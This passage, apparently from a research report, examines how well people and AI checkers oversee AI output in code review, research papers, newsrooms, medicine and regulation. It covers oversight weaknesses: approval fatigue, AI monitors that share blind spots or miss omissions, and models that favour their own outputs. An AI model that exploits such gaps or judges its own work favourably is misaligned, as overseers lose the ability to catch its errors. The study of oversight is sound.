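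An employee who reviews drafts for months may learn where the AI tends to fail and catch more errors than a newcomer would, or may see a thousand good drafts in a row and stop reading. Experiments with six cases or ten emissions tables can't show which is more likely, and none of their participants had a manager counting how many drafts they approved in an hour. In *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, Simon worries that tired or hurried journalists will simply approve what the AI produces. He adds that checking everything undercuts the speed that AI is supposed to bring, which gives managers a reason to discourage thorough checking.

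The experiments also lack consequences for the reviewer. A doctor who sends a harmful reply may injure a patient and face a lawsuit, which should make real reviewers more careful than volunteers. But *Time*'s error reports blamed the checker, not the writer, and a reviewer who expects to be blamed may reject good work or look for another job.

Evans and colleagues avoided most of these problems by planting cases in real work for nine months without noticeably raising the share of cases that showed cancer. None of the experiments on AI output described above did this. A company could do it fairly cheaply, because it already has the drafts and the reviewers.

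### AI as the checker

Companies have machines that can read a finished document and list its mistakes, which newsrooms did not have. This is the best reason to expect AI oversight to go better than the copy desk did. A model doesn't get bored, and it is cheap to run. At the rates given earlier, a 25-hour magazine check costs $1,250, whereas the best model in one recent test checked a scientific paper for errors for about 30 cents.

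Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting sentences, then gave the papers to several AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. A specialised commercial service that charged about $50 a paper caught 57. Litvak had made the errors subtler after the models found nearly all of his first set. If these errors are harder to find than those in ordinary papers, GPT-5.5 may catch a larger share in practice.

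The same run also produced 512 comments, about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven per paper matched a planted error. Nobody checked whether the others were right, though some surely were, because the original papers had flaws of their own. The machine found most of the planted errors, but a person who spent two minutes on each of the remaining 44 comments would need nearly an hour and a half per paper.

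Legal citations show the same trade-off. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that courts have received more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0 percent. If they calculated it in the usual way, only about four in ten warnings were correct. The list would still help a lawyer, since checking the flagged citations is quicker than checking them all.

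For software developers, the gain from AI comments was smaller. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code, some of them starting from a ChatGPT review. These developers accepted most of its comments, but the only significant gain was in finding minor problems. Today's models are much stronger, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use AI comments than of what AI can now find.

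### What software can settle

Some checks need no judgment. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean, and the result is equally reliable whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The computer can also check ten thousand proofs as strictly as one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

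In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a program compared the figures in AI-written briefs on companies' quarterly results with those in the companies' official filings. In one experiment, all 120 drafts were fully correct, so the experimenters had to plant mistakes, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, to test an AI reviewer. A firm that produces briefs like these might reasonably leave the numbers to software and have its reviewers focus on the commentary.

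You et al. usefully distinguish how much time and effort a check takes from how decisive it is. Verifying a proof may take months but settles the question, while a quick simulation may settle nothing if it leaves out the mechanism that matters. When a lawyer cites a case, a database can confirm that the case exists, but someone has to judge whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

Computers can check code by running tests, but a test can find only the errors that someone thought to test for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes bugs that count as errors only under an industry's conventions. One function divided an annual insurance premium by a fixed 365 days, where the insurer's convention called for the actual number of days. Another estimated interest rates between two dates with a straight-line method, where the convention called for a logarithmic one. AI reviewers caught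 between 0 and 100 percent of these bugs, depending on how many clues the code contained. Once someone has written the convention down as a test, software can find the bug every time.

### What is missing from the page

The seven errors that no AI system caught in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would have asked whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results.

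Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this weakness in medicine, where software now listens to consultations and drafts the notes. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and gave an AI judge the consultation transcript. Guessing would pick out the flawed note 50 percent of the time. Across eight designs, the judges scored it lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing.

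Omissions are harder for a model to detect than invented facts because the note contains no sentence to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues therefore had the model list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. This improved detection, but the better of their two methods found only 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of sound notes. Rewording the question or having several judges vote did not produce usable detection.

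People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though *For the record* describes omissions as particularly hard for clinicians to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can find a precedent the AI missed by reading a legal draft, only by redoing the research. A reviewer who must redo the research saves no time by using the AI.

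### Shared blind spots

Using several AI checkers would solve much of the problem if each missed different errors. Litvak's results are somewhat encouraging. All his systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone, but they also produced about 3,600 comments, or 360 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates.

The 11 systems in Litvak's table each missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors, and all 11 missed the same seven. If each system had missed errors at random, the chance of all 11 missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and very probably at least one system would have caught every error. Some overlap was inevitable, because several of the systems were versions of the same model and some errors are hard for anyone to catch. Still, a firm that estimated its risk by multiplying the individual miss rates would badly overestimate its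 protection.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* repeated its test with four models from three families, and detection again ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In the earlier one-reviewer version, all five runs on the interest-rate function raised the same irrelevant point about sorting and declared the function correct. Five matching approvals would look like strong evidence to a manager who didn't know the convention. Naito objects that a fallible verifier itself needs verifying, and that a person who signs off on its approval has certified something nobody reviewed.

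Models may also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and in the research tasks the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from one organisation, and the results don't establish whether models recognise their own style or share the misjudgment that produced the weaker work. Either would be a problem for a company that has a model write a report and then judge whether an employee's version is better. Recognition may be part of the cause. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at identifying its own news summaries, the more strongly it favoured them.

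In their paper, You and colleagues argue that AI reviewers should produce evidence that others can check, such as the result of rerunning an experiment, rather than predict the score a human reviewer would give. A person can confirm a failed calculation or a missing citation much faster than a general verdict on quality. This fits the finding in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people relied on an assistant more sensibly when they saw its evidence without its verdict. But the evidence must come from a source the paper's author does not control. You and colleagues cite a 2024 trial at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where an AI assistant checked papers against a list of requirements. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications.

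## Review of AI output at work: code, research papers and newsrooms

An experiment that lasts an hour can't show what reviewers do after months of reading AI output. Programmers have been reading it in bulk since 2025, and much of their reviewing is public. Many software projects are hosted on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the pull request, asks for corrections if necessary, and either merges it into the code or closes it. An AI coding agent can now write the change and open the pull request itself.

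### How much code people review

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite GitHub's figure that agents alone opened more than 17 million in June 2026. It is less clear whether changes have also become bigger. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, note that researchers disagree even on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's.

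Maintainers usually decide quickly on an agent's work. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents, 71.5 percent of which were merged. The median decision took less than an hour for OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot, and projects merged 82.6 percent of Codex's changes and 43 percent of Copilot's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that people may give Codex smaller, better-defined tasks, which is plausible. The person who requested a change may also have read it before opening the pull request, but an hour leaves little time for anyone else to read it.

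In 2025, many code changes written by AI agents had no record of human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had none. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. Newsrooms, by contrast, checked a smaller share of their work as they published more. The GitHub records don't show why programmers became more careful.

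The review was also less independent than these totals suggest. For 40.1 percent of the agent changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent, and the comparable figure for human changes was 21.5 percent. This resembles the stage of newsroom decline in which authors check their own work, although a developer who asks an agent for code did not write it and may read it more critically than a reporter rereads a story. Agent changes get more independent review than human changes if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

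Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers, reports worse figures. It compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers and found that merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent and median time in review by 441.5 percent. Treude and Baltes warn that a developer can now review a change in a conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. Faros would count that change as unreviewed. The academic studies rely on the same records, so they may also miss these reviews.

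### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in individual reviewers. The researchers took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during about seven months of 2025, and put each person's reviews in chronological order.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
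| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The typical agent-written change did not get smaller, so easier work does not seem to explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, with people looking less closely after many good experiences. But the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the agents' code. Better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less, so the fall in comments does not show that reviewers became careless. The waiting time is more suggestive. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours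 in the later half, probably because reviewers had longer queues.

These results are compatible with the fall in unreviewed merges. The two studies cover mostly different months, and a project can ensure that someone opens every change while each reader spends less time on it. Review of AI code is also not always less thorough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

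Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 reviewers in 31 countries about how they decide which AI-written changes deserve their time. Respondents looked for a clear reason for the change, a limited scope, testing beyond the automatic checks, an author who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code later. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else or reject it. They triaged changes by how much of the author's job they would have to do themselves, whereas the magazines triaged stories by legal risk. Their survey answers may not match what they do when they have a full queue.

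A polished explanation of code is now a weak sign of effort, because an agent can write both the explanation and the code. Reviewers then depend on the AI's own account of its work, and even a record of its reasoning may leave out how it reached its answer.

### Approving an agent's commands

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are much like the operator in the first section, who clicks to allow or refuse each action. By default, Claude Code used to require their approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

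Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to run commands. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Plans arrive less often and describe what the agent intends to do, whereas a single command can be hard to judge without knowing its purpose.

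Many users had also found ways to avoid being asked for permission. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran the program from a command line had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the command came early to about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic was preparing to use in place of the requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

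In this experiment, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software check let through. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89 percent to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since interruptions slow its product down. It does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting real files might do better. The decline over a long session is easier to believe because it matches decades of experiments on people who watch for rare faults.

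In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Here a machine took over most of the decisions, which has no equivalent in the newsroom sequence. When a magazine ran short of checkers, some stories went out with less checking or none. In Gan's formula, the mechanical share of checking went up. The remaining human job is smaller but harder, because the user sees mainly the actions that the software could not settle. It is still unknown whether people judge these few requests more carefully than they did when there were many.

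### Projects that limited submissions

Unlike a newspaper, which decides how much it prints, an open-source project receives whatever strangers send. Maintainers call low-quality, mass-produced AI output "slop". In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. Contributors opened 13 of them in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and the monthly number stayed above 320 in June and July.

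Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any submissions labelled this way, and two of those projects accounted for 42 percent of the total. This is surely an undercount, because the search misses bad submissions that maintainers closed without labelling. Part of the growth may also only show that the label became popular. The submissions came from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent just one, so banning a few persistent offenders would not have solved the problem. Maintainers typically closed the submissions within three days and usually gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from code that would not build to "looks AI to me".

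Some projects reduced what they would accept. The rules in the table come from Treude and Baltes and from *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026).

| Project | Rule on outside changes |
|---|---|
| Ghostty, a terminal program | Automatically closes those from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Accepts code only from its maintainers |
| OpenAI's Codex | Accepts no outside code |
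| tldraw and Flue | Close them automatically and ask people to propose ideas in discussions |
| Rust, a programming language | Allows AI-written changes only with disclosure and prior agreement; reviewers may close others without explanation |

Ghostty's maintainers said that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions. Writing a patch used to take hours, so few people sent one they did not care about. The Codex project gave a different reason, that writing the code "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself", which makes outsiders' code worth less than their ideas. *Agents on the Patch Path* cautions that Ladybird's policy does not show that AI was the only cause.

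GitHub supported this approach with new controls. In February 2026 it let projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to approved collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub chose which comments to publish, and it gives no figures on whether reviews improved.

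Outright closure is still the exception. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, most of them from GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects. AI was permitted or encouraged in code contributions by 83.3 percent and forbidden by 14.9 percent. Two thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change, and 43.4 percent made the human contributor accountable. These rules push checking back onto contributors, but a maintainer still reads the result, whereas a magazine that let its writers check their own work lost a separate check. The policies describe what projects ask for, and maintainers can't easily tell whether a contributor understood the code.

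Limiting submissions lets maintainers check a high share of them, but it also removes newcomers' way into a project. Treude and Baltes point out that people used to earn the right to approve changes by submitting good ones in public, and that they learned from the reviews. A project that accepts code only from its maintainers may therefore find it harder to train new ones, which is the problem Gan predicts for firms that stop hiring juniors.

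### Research papers: recruiting reviewers

Academic conferences also have to review work sent by outsiders. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, and Gan used these records to track both submissions and reviewing capacity. ICLR reviewed 1,565 submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859, or from about three per paper to about four.

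The conference achieved this partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author registered to review. If each new paper brings a new reviewer, capacity grows at the same rate as the workload. In Naito's model, this is the only condition under which reviewers never fall behind. Newspapers could not make the same demand of the people who sent them press releases.

There is some sign that reviews have become thinner. Their average length peaked at 507 words in 2022, fell to 425 in 2024 and was 439 in 2026. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Both changes are small. Reviews in 2026 were 13 percent shorter than at the peak but longer than the 404-word average of 2019. Most of the fall in confidence had happened by the 2023 conference, whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT came out. An influx of less experienced reviewers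 is a more likely cause of that early fall than AI-written papers.

Length is also a poor measure of effort now that software can write a review. ICLR's organisers describe reviewers delegating their work to AI as a related problem. A better test is whether review scores still predict outcomes such as later citations. Gan found that the rank correlation between scores and citations fell from about 0.55 for the 2019 to 2023 conferences to about 0.38 for 2024 and 2025. The newest papers have had little time to attract citations, which could explain much of the drop.

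About half of the submissions rested on benchmark results, which ICLR could in principle check by rerunning the code but does not. Gan found that the correlation fell about as much for these papers as for those based on proofs, as his formula predicts if software does almost none of the checking for either kind. Software that could check a paper's results doesn't raise the checked share until it is made part of the review.

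Recruitment may be reaching its limit. About 20 percent of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. For 2027 it allowed each author only one submission from a team with no qualified reviewer, and no more than 20 submissions overall. The organisers consider 20 far more than anyone could reasonably contribute to, and fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had submitted more than that the year before. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as for 2026. At four reviews each, these would need about 240,000 reviews.

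### Research papers: making authors spend time

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tightened its rules for 2027. Its committee argued that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and an author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors may use AI if they disclose it, and reviewers may use it with the authors' consent.

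The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC list of submissions has 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been under the old rules, so we can't tell from this figure whether the new rules discouraged anyone. Still, a cap per author is a weak limit on total submissions when the number of authors can grow.

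The video is the more interesting experiment because it makes submitting a paper take effort again. An author who let a model write the paper must still explain it on camera for 20 minutes. Watching all 1,665 videos would take nearly 700 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch them. Reviewers may, however, reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merit. This lets them triage papers quickly, but a talk tests whether the author understands the work rather than whether the proof is right, so a nervous speaker with a correct proof could be rejected. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027.

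Both conferences are more like the open-source projects than the magazines. They made their rules when submissions surged, and they openly described the burden. Magazines seldom told readers that online stories got less checking than printed ones. Unlike a publisher, a conference also has a reason to protect its reviewers, because its reputation depends on selection and it earns little by accepting more papers.

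### Newsrooms that publish AI-assisted copy

News organisations now have to decide who checks AI output, often after cutting the staff who checked reporters' work. Simon explains that in news, a human in the loop is often an editor who reviews and corrects an AI system's first draft. The German regional tabloid *Express*, for example, publishes mostly AI-generated articles under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI, with a note naming the editor responsible for checking them.

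For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard. The work tends to fall on middle managers who are already busy. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, called middle management "super packed".

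Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI products at the Indian news site *Scroll*, told Sharma that staff now check AI-assisted text much more closely than copy they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing, which tires them. *Scroll* therefore limits how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review, and is the only newsroom in Sharma's article to do so. If *Scroll* holds back the drafts nobody has time to review, the limit works like the old magazine rule that nothing went to print unchecked. Sharma does not say how large the limit is or what happens to drafts that exceed it.

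Other editors doubt that one person reading one draft at a time is enough. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants people to look for patterns across the whole output as well. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, gives the example of a translation system that overuses male pronouns, which nobody could spot in one text but which would be obvious in 10,000. Copy desks never did this kind of audit, though it comes after publication unless someone tests the system first.

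There is almost no evidence on whether editors really read the drafts. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, said it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" and to end up with a nearly finished article. In a six-country Reuters Institute survey that Simon cites, only a third of people thought journalists always or often check what generative AI produces, but that measures the public's trust, not journalists' habits. The invented quotations at *Ars Technica* and Mediahuis show that the check sometimes fails or never happens, but nobody has counted how often. Newsrooms that rely on human review could find out by planting a few errors in drafts, as researchers did with mammograms. No newsroom in Sharma's article mentions having tried this.

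A summary of Sharma's article shows how small the slips can be. Media Helping Media, a journalism training site, used Claude to extract the article's main points, which its staff then reworked into *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*, a guide for editors. The guide says *Scroll* has a "daily" limit on how much AI-generated text staff check, but Sharma does not describe the limit as daily. Either the software or a person may have added the word, and it could be right. The site promises rigorous human fact-checking of everything AI produces, and comparing the sentence with the original would have taken a minute.

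## Rules and appointments: who creates AI oversight roles and what power they hold

The newsrooms in Sharma's article decided for themselves how to check AI drafts. For other AI oversight roles, a law, a government agreement or a company's appointment creates the role and sets its powers. A verification desk worked when its staff were independent of the author, could see the evidence, could hold an item back and had enough time to check each one. These conditions are also a good test of AI oversight roles, and none of the arrangements below clearly meets all of them.

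### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

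On paper this reviewer has more power than *Rolling Stone*'s checker, who could only raise a query. But Article 14 mostly governs the design of the software, and a stop button is little use to an employee whose manager punishes delays. Article 26 of the Act therefore requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include time, but neither article limits how many cases a person may handle in an hour or requires the reviewer to be independent of the department that bought the software. A recruiter who can see each applicant's score and the reasons for it might satisfy Article 14 without ever opening the applications the software ranked last.

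Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that this clause puts the duty on the system's supplier and neglects the conditions in which people use the system. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since bad advice lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. But they look at the same image, and both know the software proposed the match, so the real figure is probably between one in 25 and one in five. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national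 law considers the requirement disproportionate.

It is hard to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments. Checklists are simple but may not show whether the oversight works, while experiments cost more and depend on the workplace. One such experiment would be to plant errors among a company's real cases. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have less specific rules on human involvement in automated decisions.

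Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed it. According to *Article 14*, an online edition of the text, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Many organisations will therefore set up their review of AI output before they have to comply, and established routines may be hard to change. Most of the magazines that Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed in 2016 had still not extended their print checks to the web.

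### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures the company fixes any problems.

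Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but American law requires listed companies to have an audit, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the firms should police themselves.

The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before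 the standards exist, and the committee could meet before the auditor has found anything. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The external auditor is the most independent checker, although the company chooses and presumably pays it. The published commitments do not specify what an auditor may see, whether it may publish its findings or whether it can delay a model's release. An auditor who finds a broken control apparently reports it to the board committee, which decides what to do. *Rolling Stone* also left the decision to the checker's superiors.

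### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluation of AI companies depends heavily on access to their internal data. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined such data from Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

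Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had seen the evidence, so it was in a much better position than the checker at *Der Spiegel* who had to believe the author, but METR's readers have to believe METR. Magazine readers also have to trust a checker who has heard a confidential tape that they never will. This works if readers trust the checker's independence, but an evaluator that wants access again has some reason to avoid offending the company.

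Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, since methods for speeding up research would be valuable to its competitors. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had described an acceleration already under way. The two accounts may be compatible, depending on how much acceleration the threshold requires, but the public can't check this without the redacted evidence. A regulator with access to the full report could check it without revealing anything to competitors.

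METR's influence came from publication. It could not hold back a model. The assessment covered the pace of research at the company and did not approve any particular release.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Internal reviewers usually see more than outsiders, but their employer can dismiss them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the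 company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both may be partly true. An employee can break an information rule while doing the job they were hired to do, especially if it involves briefing outsiders. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. The accord's internal teams will depend on their employers in the same way. Canby's checkers at *The New Yorker* also depended on their editors' support, but they did not need to pass the magazine's secrets to an outside auditor.

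Companies could make such disputes less likely by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell the evaluator. They could also require the board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone on the internal safety team. Managers could then no longer decide alone whether a critic had leaked carelessly, though someone who had could still be dismissed.

### Utah's planned retreat from full review

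In Utah, Nolla Health has published its plan for reducing human review in stages. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which AI issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's appointment. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI proposes a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that any non-topical medication goes to the company's clinicians. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages. The table shows them alongside a calculation of how much a record without serious harm would prove.

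| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length | Rate of serious harm still possible if none has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks | Up to 3% |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks | Up to 0.6% |
| All later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given | Depends on the number of patients |

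The last column uses the usual 95 percent confidence level, and its second figure assumes a total of 500 patients. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) described the final sample as weekly, but the company's announcement, as quoted by ABC News, described it as monthly. Moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

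At the start, the physicians have most of the power and time that a magazine checker had. They can block a prescription, and 100 patients over at least four weeks means at most about five cases per working day. But they review only the answers and photographs that the app collected, so they may not notice that it failed to ask an important question. Reviewers of AI-written medical notes struggle to detect this kind of omission. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but old cases can't show whether the app asks new patients the right questions. It would help if a dermatologist also examined some of the first 100 patients in person.

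The agreement rate is good evidence only if the physicians decide before they see the AI's answer, because automation bias will otherwise raise it. If both physicians wrote their own prescriptions first, the company could also measure how often they agree with each other. An AI that agrees with a doctor 95 percent of the time is doing well if two doctors agree only 92 percent of the time, and less well if they almost always agree. One hundred cases are enough for a rough test. A system with a true agreement rate of 90 percent would score 95 or better only about 6 percent of the time, although one at 93 percent would do so nearly 30 percent of the time.

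Once physicians review cases only afterwards, they can no longer stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. The main justification for this step is the kind of harm involved. An unsuitable acne cream will usually do little damage in a week, and the physician can then change it. The same agreement rate would not justify the step for a drug that can injure someone with the first dose.

Reviewing only a sample of cases requires evidence that the system will stay as good as it was. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician reviews 10 percent of them, and an update doubles the disagreement rate from 5 percent to 10. If the company investigates whenever the sample contains ten or more disagreements, it has a 45 percent chance of missing the change in the first month. With only 100 prescriptions a month, the sample would be ten cases and could show very little. While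 the pilot is small, a fixed minimum number of reviews would be safer than a fixed percentage. After a major update, physicians should also go back to reviewing every case, since the earlier record belongs to a different system.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that such thresholds can matter. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, and physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. That rate would have failed Nolla's 95 percent test. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, but the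 state has started an independent review.

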